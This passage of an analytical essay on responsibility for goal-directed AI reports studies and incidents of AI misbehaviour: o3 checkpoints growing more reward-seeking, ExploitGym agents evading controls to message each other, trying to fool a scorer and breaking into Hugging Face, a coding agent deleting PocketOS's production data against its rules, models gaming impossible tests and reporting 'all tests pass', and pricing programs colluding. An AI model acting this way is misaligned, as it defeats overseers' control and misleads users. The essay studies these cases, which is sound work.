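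*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, presents a way to separate the two. The researchers generated thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If each copy does what its own documents say the grader rewards, the model is seeking reward.

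Most of the preferences were trivial, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code, and neither option was inherently better. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. It usually identified the right party, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

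They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive points in a training run that included no safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, whether the conflict was with the users, the leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to the grader specifically, rather than to authority in general.

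In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then either keep the promise or break it to complete a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
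| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. A developer who saw only the 9% would miss this and think the version fairly trustworthy.

On two of the four main coding tests, the increase during training was small or uncertain. The researchers cannot rule out that their documents favoured one party in some way they missed, and safety training might have changed the results. The size of the effect also varies between models. Højmark and colleagues measured how far ordinary models and versions trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's supposed preference. The shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, but only from 2 to 15 for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

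Researchers have also begun to study why reward-seeking spreads. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computing, favours strategies such as reward-seeking that work across many kinds of task. *Physics of RL*, which describes an earlier toy model, similarly reports that reward-seeking can come to dominate when training is varied enough, even if it is rare at first.

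Some invented numbers show why variety in training tasks might matter. Suppose training includes 1,000 successful attempts, spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. Training then has at most 100 chances to reinforce a trick that works on only one kind of task, but up to 1,000 chances to reinforce a habit of working out what the grader checks. With 100 kinds of task, it has at most 10 chances to reinforce the trick and still up to 1,000 to reinforce the habit.

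However, a habit of sincerely doing what the user wants is just as general, so variety alone cannot explain why reward-seeking would beat it. Reward-seeking's advantage has to come from tasks where the grader rewards something nobody wanted. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested models in four games with such loopholes and found that the models often learned to exploit them without being told to.

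These results are harder to reconcile with the first view than the theorem is. People chose the grader and the tasks, but no one told the model to satisfy the grader against its developers' interests. They set such a goal only in the sense that they set up the process that produced it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent has to use a known weakness in a program to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions made clear that only the intended weakness counted. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

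METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

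In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on a "rather narrow testing goal" and said that they broke in to get the test's solutions. According to METR, however, the agents worked out within hours how to produce the flag for any task, but they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to fool this scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags.

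The goal of passing the test therefore explains the break-in only when combined with a false belief about the scoring. Some agents also lowered their own chances of passing by volunteering for experiments that would probably ruin their task, so that the others could learn from the result. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but gave helping their peers as a reason to join. OpenAI thinks the habit of cooperating came from training in which agents did better by working together through an official tool.

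Fenoglio said the models in the incident optimised their goal in a way nobody had specified. That fits an agent trying to pass its own test, but not one that gave up its chance of passing to help other agents cheat, because no person had given it that goal. METR had to use AI agents to read most of the records and warns that those AI agents made mistakes, so its account of why the agents it studied acted as they did is less certain than its account of what they did.

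Part of the explanation is that many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Training had also rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing it, but it found a way to copy the original and received a high score. This general kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

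Nobody seems to have predicted an attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI had plenty of warning that its agents might go out of bounds:

- In May, an agent with an impossible training task tried to get around the block on internet access. Others began leaving each other notes, and a team at OpenAI noticed both the notes and some forbidden internet use.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym agents. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
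- On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, but within two days of its resuming work the agents had found another way to exchange messages.

Hugging Face made the break-in public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it with its own test until 20 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signs could have led to a faster response.

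This does not fit Matthias's argument, which requires a surprise that nobody is to blame for. OpenAI could not have known which company its agents would attack, but it had seen them do similar things on a smaller scale. It also had more control than it used. In later experiments with the same test, OpenAI found that adding the standing instructions and surrounding software used in its products could cut the agents' tendency to break into systems more than a hundredfold. Johnson and Verdicchio could fairly cite this as evidence that designers control their machines. But it also means that the same task can lead to very different behaviour, depending on choices unrelated to the task's goal.

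### The deleted database

A machine can also do serious damage while pursuing an ordinary goal. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, that the agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that the deletion took nine seconds.

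During a routine task, an AI coding agent found login details that did not match and responded by deleting a storage volume that held PocketOS's live data and recent backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old copy until Railway, the company that hosted the data, restored the rest from its own off-site backups, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*.

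People had foreseen the general danger, since the agent was working under safety rules, but Crane had not foreseen that an access token, a digital key that the agent found and used, would allow it to delete the data. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises some scepticism about details that come from the chatbot itself, which is sensible because a language model can write a convincing confession whatever caused the act.

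Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agent was seeking reward or had any goal besides its assignment. Fixing the login details was a sub-goal, and deleting the volume was a badly chosen means to it. So far, the first view describes the case well. But that view also holds that machines act within limits that people set, and people had set two conflicting limits here. The written rules forbade what the agent did, but the token permitted it, and only the token determined what the agent could do.

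The theorem suggests adding whatever the goal left out. Safety rules are an attempt to do that, but in this case they did not protect the data. A confirmation step before the deletion, or a backup stored elsewhere under PocketOS's control, would have been a better safeguard because neither depends on what the agent is trying to do.

### Do newer agents set their own goals?

*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) argues that newer AI agents do more than choose means. Earlier systems served externally specified goals, whereas newer ones are "representing, evaluating, and revising their own goals". The article calls this "synthetic teleology", an engineered capacity to generate and regulate goals through continual self-evaluation, and does not claim that it requires consciousness. Popa, by contrast, holds that a machine's goals are always human.

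The two sides partly mean different things by a goal. The article is a theoretical proposal, and its main examples are agents that divide a task into parts, criticise their own work and change their plans. Those agents revise their sub-goals. If the owner of the repricing shop asked an agent to raise profit, and it switched from changing prices to advertising, it would also be revising a sub-goal. It would be revising its end goal only if it stopped pursuing profit and pursued, say, customers' happiness instead. Planning and self-criticism are not evidence that agents revise their end goals.

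Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* explains the evidence better. It observes that current AI systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing code that handles only the cases in a test. Their behaviour is still somewhat incoherent, but it increasingly seems to come from a drive to do well in training and evaluation. On this account the goal comes from training, and neither the user nor the agent chose it. The late version of o3 fits this description, as do most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Even the agents that sacrificed their own tasks were probably following a habit acquired in training. There is no sign that any of these systems considered what was worth pursuing and chose a new goal.

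Popa can reply that people also designed the training, and did so for human purposes. The designers' purpose explained the mental-health program's caution fairly well, but it is a poor guide to what the ExploitGym agents did. OpenAI wanted an accurate measurement of the agents' ability, and the agents spent days trying to falsify it.

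## What people do when they set only a goal

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did things that nobody at OpenAI had chosen. But letting a machine choose can be convenient. A shop owner who types "maximise profit" never has to write "charge more when people are cold", and may prefer not to think about whether the program will do so.

### Cheating by dial

To find out whether people take advantage of this, Köbis and colleagues used a standard test of honesty. Participants roll a die in private and earn one cent for each point they report. Over ten rolls, an honest person earns 35 cents on average, while someone who always reports a 6 earns 60. The sums are small, but other researchers have found that behaviour in this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive selling.

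In the first experiment, 597 people took part in one of four groups. One group reported its own rolls. The others had to leave the reporting to a machine, which each group instructed differently:

- by rules, stating which number to report for each of the six possible rolls
- by examples, choosing one of three sets of past reports to train the machine: one honest, one sometimes too high, and one that was always 6
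- by a goal, setting a dial with seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

In a second experiment with 801 people, those in the machine groups could report for themselves if they preferred. About half still delegated, and their results closely matched those of the first experiment.

| Who reported the rolls | Share of people who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | about 95% |
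| A machine following the participant's rules | about 75% |
| A machine trained on examples the participant chose | about 50% |
| A machine with a goal the participant set | about 15% |

Between a third and a half of the people with the dial cheated as much as they could, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research. Some of the others may have moved the dial only slightly away from accuracy.

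Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to deniability. Most people don't like to see themselves, or be seen, as dishonest. Anyone who cheats by giving the machine rules has to write something like "if the roll is 2, report 6", which is plainly a lie. Turning a dial towards profit only expresses a wish for money, and the machine selects lying as the way to get it.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Honesty also fell from 95% to 75% among people who wrote rules, even though rules offer no deniability, and the researchers had not expected this. Having a machine tell the lie may make cheating easier even for people who spell the lie out. The researchers had also predicted that more people would delegate if they could give examples or a goal, but the kind of instruction made no difference. People used deniability when they had it but did not seem to seek it out. Participants' answers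 about their moral emotions showed no clear pattern.

People can avoid telling a machine to cheat and still know that it will. When the researchers asked a separate group what a machine trained on each set of examples would do, the most common answer was correct each time. Someone who chose the set of all sixes could hardly claim to be surprised by the result, so the cheating leaves no responsibility gap of Matthias's kind. A shop owner who asks a program for profit has a better excuse, because a shop has many honest ways to make money and the owner may sincerely expect the program to use them. In the die-roll task, a machine can raise profit only by lying.

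### Asking in words

People now instruct most AI agents in sentences. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for the die-roll task, both for a human agent and for a machine. About a quarter said they had asked for some cheating, which is close to the figure for rules and far below the figure for the dial. Independent readers put the share at 40%. Written requests for cheating were probably less common than with the dial partly because people had to find their own words for a false report, whereas they could choose a respectable phrase on the dial.

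The participants did not ask the machine to cheat more than they asked the human to. The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax task, in which people declared their earnings and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. In this task, people gave machines slightly less honest instructions, wanting them to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents.

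Human and machine agents differed much more. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that in the die-roll task, human agents carried out 42% of the requests for full cheating, even though they earned a bonus for complying, while OpenAI's GPT-4 carried out 93%. In the tax task, the figures were 26% and 61%. Three other models from 2024 also usually complied. The most effective remedy was a sentence in the user's instructions that explicitly forbade misreporting. General reminders about fairness worked less well.

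Those compliance rates are out of date, and newer models differ greatly from one another. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes 600 attempts, made in September and October 2026, at coding tasks that were impossible because one test contradicted the rest of the task. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, and they reported the contradictory test in 238 of them. Three other models cheated 264 times and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of those cases. When a model has cheated to make the tests pass, its report that "all tests pass" is literally true, so a user who checks only whether the goal was met will not notice the cheating.

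Nobody in this experiment asked for cheating, so it doesn't show how the same models would respond to a dishonest user. But when models differ this much, a person can get dishonest work just by choosing a model that cheats. In a supplementary experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people picked an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

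After trying the task both ways, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future. The researchers therefore suggest always giving people the option not to delegate, perhaps as the default. That option is practical for ten die rolls, but it would not help a shop that has to set 4,800 prices each day.

### Whether the result feels like one's own

Psychologists use "sense of agency" for the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. They can ask people about it directly or measure it through intentional binding, the tendency to judge the time between a deliberate action and its effect as shorter than it was. The longer the interval seems, the weaker the sense of agency probably is.

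Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, measured agency through both time estimates and direct questions. In their first experiment, participants pressed a key, the computer spoke a command in a synthetic voice, and an outcome followed. The second experiment used a game, so that the outcome would mean more to them. Participants had a sense of agency over the computer's immediate response. Their time estimates showed no such feeling about the final outcome, but when asked, they judged that they had caused it if it was meaningful and their command had been specific.

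A goal is usually less specific than a rule, so people who set goals may be less inclined to see the results as their own doing. That would fit the die-roll results, although choosing a key to press is very different from running a shop. The missing sense of agency may also have little to do with machines. Didion and colleagues based their experiment on earlier research with pairs of people, in which the person who gave the signal had no sense of agency over the final outcome either. They conclude that designers who want users to take responsibility should prompt them to stop and reflect.

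The amount of automation also matters, but the evidence is mixed. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, had people steer a simulated aircraft away from conflicts while an autopilot took over more or less of the work. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* explains that the more the autopilot did, the longer the interval seemed between pressing the final button and seeing the result. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, found almost the reverse when people followed a moving target with a joystick. Automation strengthened their sense of agency, which began to decline only above 90% automation.

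The joystick users were moving the whole time, and the help made the cursor go where they wanted. Someone who sets a goal and walks away is more like the pilot whose autopilot does nearly everything.

In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a survey of 21 people about household robots, having a third party program or operate the robot reduced the sense of agency more than the robot's autonomy did. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (2025) reports that people felt less agency when they wrote emails by answering an AI's questions than when they wrote their own prompts. Both results suggest that people mind losing the initiative more than losing the work, though neither study is strong evidence by itself.

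### Whether the machine takes the blame

In 2017 Air Berlin went bankrupt, and ticket prices at its main domestic rival, Lufthansa, rose sharply. Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms".

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether people can avoid punishment by delegating to a machine. Their 149 participants solved logic puzzles and then decided whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's bonus. For some the agent was another person, and for others it was a program that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. Participants could then raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4, depending on whether that person had delegated and whether the answer was right.

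| After a wrong answer | Average reward if the decision-maker used their own answer | Average reward if the decision-maker delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Agent was a person | €0.73 | €0.83 |
| Agent was a machine | €0.85 | €1.30 |

People who delegated to a machine that then failed were blamed less than people who failed by themselves, and ended up about 44 cents better off. Delegating to a person brought no significant advantage. After a right answer, people who had delegated received as much credit as those who had not.

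This is weak evidence for a general rule. The effect was small and barely statistically significant. Finding a significant difference in one group but not the other also does not show that the two groups differ. People did not exploit the advantage either, since 56% delegated to the machine and 46% to the person, a difference that could easily be chance. Those who delegated were mainly people who doubted their own answers.

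The result can be reconciled with the cases in which the public blamed pilots and plant operators for failures they could hardly control, because those people were operating the equipment when things went wrong, whereas the participants had handed the task over beforehand. The person who sets a machine's goal may well be blamed less than the person who watches over it.

### How much of the outcome is the reviewer's

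Organisations often respond to such worries by having a person review what the machine recommends. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much that person contributes. The measure uses entropy, a number that expresses how uncertain a result is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result that is certain has an entropy of 0. If *Y* is the machine's recommendation and *Z* is what finally happens, then

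human share = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the outcome, and *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the recommendation. In the model, only the reviewer can account for the remaining uncertainty. The share is 0 if the recommendation always determines the outcome, and 1 if knowing the recommendation doesn't help predict the outcome.

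Suppose a bank's program recommends approving half of all loans and refusing the other half. A loan officer makes the final decision and overrides 2% of the recommendations in each direction. The bank still approves half of the loans, so *H*(*Z*) = 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is

−(0.02 × log₂ 0.02 + 0.98 × log₂ 0.98) ≈ 0.113 + 0.029 ≈ 0.14 bits

The officer signed every decision but, by this measure, contributed only about 14% of the outcome. If the officer had overridden the machine 10% of the time, the share would be about 47%.

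The measure captures how much influence a person has, not whether that influence is good. An officer who tossed a coin for every loan would have a share of 100%, while one who studied each application carefully, and would have stopped a bad recommendation but never met one, would have a share of 0. The calculation also assumes that the system's behaviour is stable and its probabilities are known. Douer and Meyer call the result causal responsibility, which they distinguish from moral and legal responsibility. The measure is most useful for showing when an employer holds people answerable for decisions they hardly affect.

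In the example of a weapon that identifies targets, an operator who makes the best use of the information has a share below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects. In the model, the share is the same whether the weapon needs the operator's approval to fire or fires unless the operator stops it. But the share can be much higher if the operator and the designers disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is. Likewise, a shop owner who cares more about angry customers than the developer did would have good reason to overrule the pricing program, even if it predicts sales better.

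*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model on 60 people. The participants played quality inspectors who judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, aided by a machine's red or green signal. Half of them had a harder version of the task, and everyone worked with both an accurate and a less accurate machine.

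| Inspector and machine | Best share for the inspector | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate inspector, less accurate machine | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate inspector, accurate machine | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate inspector, less accurate machine | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate inspector, accurate machine | 47% | 60% |

The less accurate inspectors overruled the accurate machine far too often, and would have done better to follow its signal every time. So a larger human share is not always an improvement, but it helps when the reviewer knows something the machine doesn't or wants something its designers didn't allow for. The inspectors' ratings of their own contribution followed their actual share fairly closely, so they noticed when the machine was contributing most.

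### Approvals that outrun attention

The inspectors judged one simple item at a time and learned immediately whether they were right. A person who reviews the work of AI agents often has neither advantage. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) considers software teams in which agents write changes to a program, automated tests check them, and a person must approve each change.

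Let *G* be the number of decisions that need approval each day, and *H* the number that a reviewer can understand well enough to judge. (This *H* has nothing to do with entropy.) A reviewer who needs 15 minutes per change can judge 32 in an eight-hour day. If the agents produce 200, that leaves 2.4 minutes for each. The argument is then:

1. Agents can work in parallel, so *G* can grow almost without limit, while *H* depends on human time and attention.
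2. When *G* is far above *H*, reviewers stop examining the changes and approve them because the automated tests have passed.
3. The reviewer still has the authority to approve but no longer understands the decision, and nobody else has both the authority and the understanding.
4. So there is no one to whom others can properly attribute the decision, even though everyone followed the procedure.

Romanchuk and Bondar call this a responsibility vacuum. They argue that extra automated tests make it worse, because a reviewer short of time will look at the test results instead of the code. An organisation can slow the agents down, make someone responsible for whole batches of changes, or let the system decide and accept liability for what it does.

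The first two steps are convincing, although the argument is conceptual and has no data behind it. The last step goes too far. The manager who decided to run enough agents to produce 200 changes a day with one reviewer could easily have worked out that most changes would go unread, and so is to blame even if the reviewer is not. The proposal to make someone responsible for whole batches partly reflects this point. Extra tests may also make the software safer, even if they leave the reviewer with less understanding of it.

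### How closely people supervise coding agents

Anthropic has published figures on Claude Code, its programming agent, which until recently asked users to approve each action by default. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in making the product look safe with less supervision, but few others have data on this scale.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. In other cases, users interrupted because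 the agent was too slow or because they had already received enough help.

People were also less involved in harder tasks. Among other companies' agents that run on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex. Because a goal leaves more undecided in a complex task, people were least involved when the agent had the most to decide. Claude Code partly made up for this by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. An AI model made these classifications without access to any review that took place outside the system.

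People may approve requests without checking them carefully. They tire of checking, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users aren't paying attention.

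The company therefore had a research firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replace one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue cannot fully explain the low refusal rate, since most testers missed the command even at the beginning. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose, so real users may be more careful.

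An automated check by another AI blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their review to the check would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point. Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual and team users in August 2026, which gave a machine much of the supervision as well as the work. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

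These results weaken the case for relying on a confirmation step to prevent accidents like the one at PocketOS. A request to confirm the deletion would have given someone a chance to save the database, but that person might well have approved the request if it had looked like every other one.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single actions. Users may reject some plans as a matter of taste, but a plan sets out sub-goals and means together before the agent acts on them, and a user can judge it without understanding every command.

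In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) also call for fewer, better-placed checks, concentrated before actions that are consequential, hard to reverse or likely to affect other people. They examined 63 public documents about AI agents, including research papers and technical manuals. Records of what an agent did were clearly visible in 37, but only six made clear where a person or a rule could stop it, and only one clearly described how anyone could challenge the result. Companies may have controls that they do not publish, and the sample was not meant to be representative. In the repricing shop, a well-placed check could be a single question to the owner before the program first charges more for a heater than it ever has.

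## Machines told to make a profit

Requiring a pricing program to ask before it sets a record price would catch a sudden jump in one shop. But prices can also rise gradually because two sellers' programs respond to each other, and then no single change looks unusual. People who turned the dial towards profit in the die-roll task could easily foresee that the machine would lie, but an owner who tells a program to maximise long-run profit may not foresee that it will learn to stop competing.

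### Why high prices can last

Suppose two shops sell identical phone chargers that cost them $4 each. Every week 100 people buy a charger from whichever shop is cheaper, or split evenly if the prices match. Each shop can charge only $10 or $8. The table shows one shop's weekly profit.

| | Other shop charges $10 | Other shop charges $8 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge $10 | $300 | $0 |
| Charge $8 | $400 | $200 |

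If the shops competed for only one week, each would earn more by charging $8, whatever the other charged. Each would then earn $200, although each would earn $300 if both charged $10. Economists call the price that results from this kind of rivalry the competitive price, and the price a single owner of both shops would choose the monopoly price.

The shops meet every week, however. One that undercuts the other earns $400 once, but if the other shop then charges $8 for good, both earn $200 from then on. Let *d* be what a dollar of next week's profit is worth to a shop today. Staying at $10 is worth 300 + 300*d* + 300*d*² + … = 300/(1 − *d*), and undercutting is worth 400 + 200*d*/(1 − *d*). Staying is at least as good if

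300 ≥ 400(1 − *d*) + 200*d*, which means *d* ≥ ½.

So the high price can last if each shop values next week's profit at least half as much as this week's, as almost any real business does. The threshold is the same if the shops can charge any price up to $10. In that case, a shop that undercuts by a cent makes nearly $600 once, but then the price falls to about $4 and profit disappears.

The shops don't have to speak to each other, because each only has to expect that a price cut will provoke another one. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it costs buyers an extra $200 a week. But charging $8 every week is just as stable. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) that the theory shows which outcomes can last but not which one a particular pair of sellers will reach, so researchers have turned to experiments.

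### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two pricing programs compete in a simulated market. Both used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each program could choose from 15 prices and remembered the two prices from the previous round, which makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For every price in every situation it kept a score, *Q*, that estimated present and future profit, so it had 3,375 scores in all. After each round it updated one of them:

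new *Q* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q* + *α* × (profit this round + *d* × best *Q* in the next situation)

Here *α* sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and *d* is the value of the next round, as before. The programs first chose prices at random, then gradually shifted to the price with the highest score.

This can produce a high price, as the example of the two shops shows. Suppose *d* is 0.9, both shops charged $10 last week, and the other shop will respond to any price cut by charging $8 permanently. The score for staying at $10 will settle at 300/(1 − 0.9) = $3,000, and the score for cutting to $8 will settle at 400 + 0.9 × 2,000 = $2,200. The program stays at $10 because that score is higher. Nobody has to tell it to cooperate or who its rival is.

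Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting of the programs. The programs captured 70% to 90% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. For the charger shops, 80% would mean $280 a week each. If one program cut its price, the other punished it with cuts of its own, and both gradually returned to the old level. When the researchers lowered *d* to 0.35, so that future punishment hardly mattered, that share dropped to 16%, and up to 12 points of that could come from rounding prices to the nearest of the 15. This is good evidence that punishment kept the prices high, since programs that had failed to learn would not have responded this way.

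The researchers chose the profit goal, the length of the memory and the weight given to future profits, but not the high price or the punishment. A firm that used such a program could also say that it did not choose these, and it might not be held liable, because competition policy typically targets only explicit agreements between rivals.

The main objection is that the programs learn too slowly. At mid-range settings they needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle on a strategy, which would take 97 years for a shop that reprices every hour. *Artificial Collusion*, an article in *Management Science*, argues that Q-learning finds collusive strategies only on timescales that are irrelevant to a firm, and only if competitors commit to the same algorithm. Calvano and colleagues concede that the timescale is an open issue but note that prices begin to rise much earlier. A firm could train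 its program in a simulation first, but the program would then face rivals that had trained on something else.

### Trading programs that hold back

In financial markets, programs can do something similar with the size of their orders. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a working paper from the Wharton School and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated two Q-learning programs that knew what an asset would be worth at the end of each round. If the asset was worth more than its price, both had reason to buy. But big orders push the price up, so the two would make the most money together if both bought little, though either could make more in a single round by buying more.

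The researchers ran 1,000 sessions per experiment, each until no strategy had changed for a million rounds, which took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds. Under a wide range of conditions, the programs earned more than they would have under competition, without communicating. They did so in two ways, depending on how informative the market price was.

When there was little random trading and many investors ignored the latest news, a sharp price movement signaled that someone had placed a large order. The programs learned to trade cautiously after moderate movements and aggressively after sharp ones, which punished large orders. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence". When random trading made prices too noisy for this strategy, the programs usually still traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned. The paper calls this "artificial stupidity".

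To see how the flaw works, suppose a cautious order reliably earns 6, while a bold one earns 60 or loses 40 with equal chance, which is 10 on average. The program starts with the correct score of 10 for bold orders and gives each new result a weight of 0.1. One loss lowers the score to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5. That is less than 6, so the program stops placing bold orders and rarely gets the results that would correct the score. One win raises the score to 15, but the program keeps placing bold orders, and their results bring the score back towards 10. Bad luck therefore distorts the score for longer than good luck does. If both programs give up on bold orders, both make more money.

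Other investors bear the cost, because the market becomes less liquid and its prices less accurate. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, whereas the paper says there was no agreement, communication or intent. This is a fair complaint about the word, especially for programs that hold back by mistake. But the other investors are still worse off, and without an agreement they have nobody to complain to. The programs' owners would not have chosen the mistake either, since each could earn more by fixing it, at least until the other did the same.

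### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) prove in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that banning programs that punish price cuts would not be enough to prevent collusive prices. In their model, one seller uses a "no-regret" program, which in the long run does at least as well as if it had always charged any single price. The other seller picks prices at random with fixed odds and never reacts to its competitor, so it cannot threaten anyone.

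Suppose the charger shops can now charge any whole number of dollars. One tosses a coin each week to choose between $10 and $7. The other uses a no-regret program, whose average weekly profit depends on its price as follows.

| Program's price | $5 | $6 | $7 | $8 | $9 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average profit | $100 | $200 | $225 | $200 | $250 | $150 |

The program learns to charge $9 and sells only when the coin-tossing shop charges $10. That shop sells only in its $7 weeks and averages $150. Buyers pay $8 on average. Both shops earn more than the $50 each they would have earned by undercutting each other a dollar at a time until the price was $5, even though neither has threatened the other or agreed to anything.

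Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that something like this happens with any no-regret program, as long as the other seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. Their calculations suggest that prices reach at least 74% of the monopoly level. With a stricter kind of no-regret program and the right odds, neither seller could gain by switching to different software. The proof covers two sellers and a fixed number of buyers who still buy when the price rises, though real buyers often would not.

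The computer scientist Jason Hartline proposes requiring every seller to use the stricter kind of program, which would bring prices down to the competitive level, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) adds that a regulator who audited each seller would catch the one pushing prices up. In the example, the audit would show that the coin-tossing shop, facing a competitor at $9, made $150 a week when a steady $8 would have made $400. But Aaron Roth, who helped write the proof, told Quanta that one way to have regret is "just to be kind of dumb". A shopkeeper who is merely bad at pricing would fail the same audit, even though bad pricing has never been illegal.

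### Language models as sellers

The objection about time does not apply to language models, because they are already trained. Firms have started to use them. Delta Air Lines, for example, has announced that generative AI helps set some of its domestic fares.

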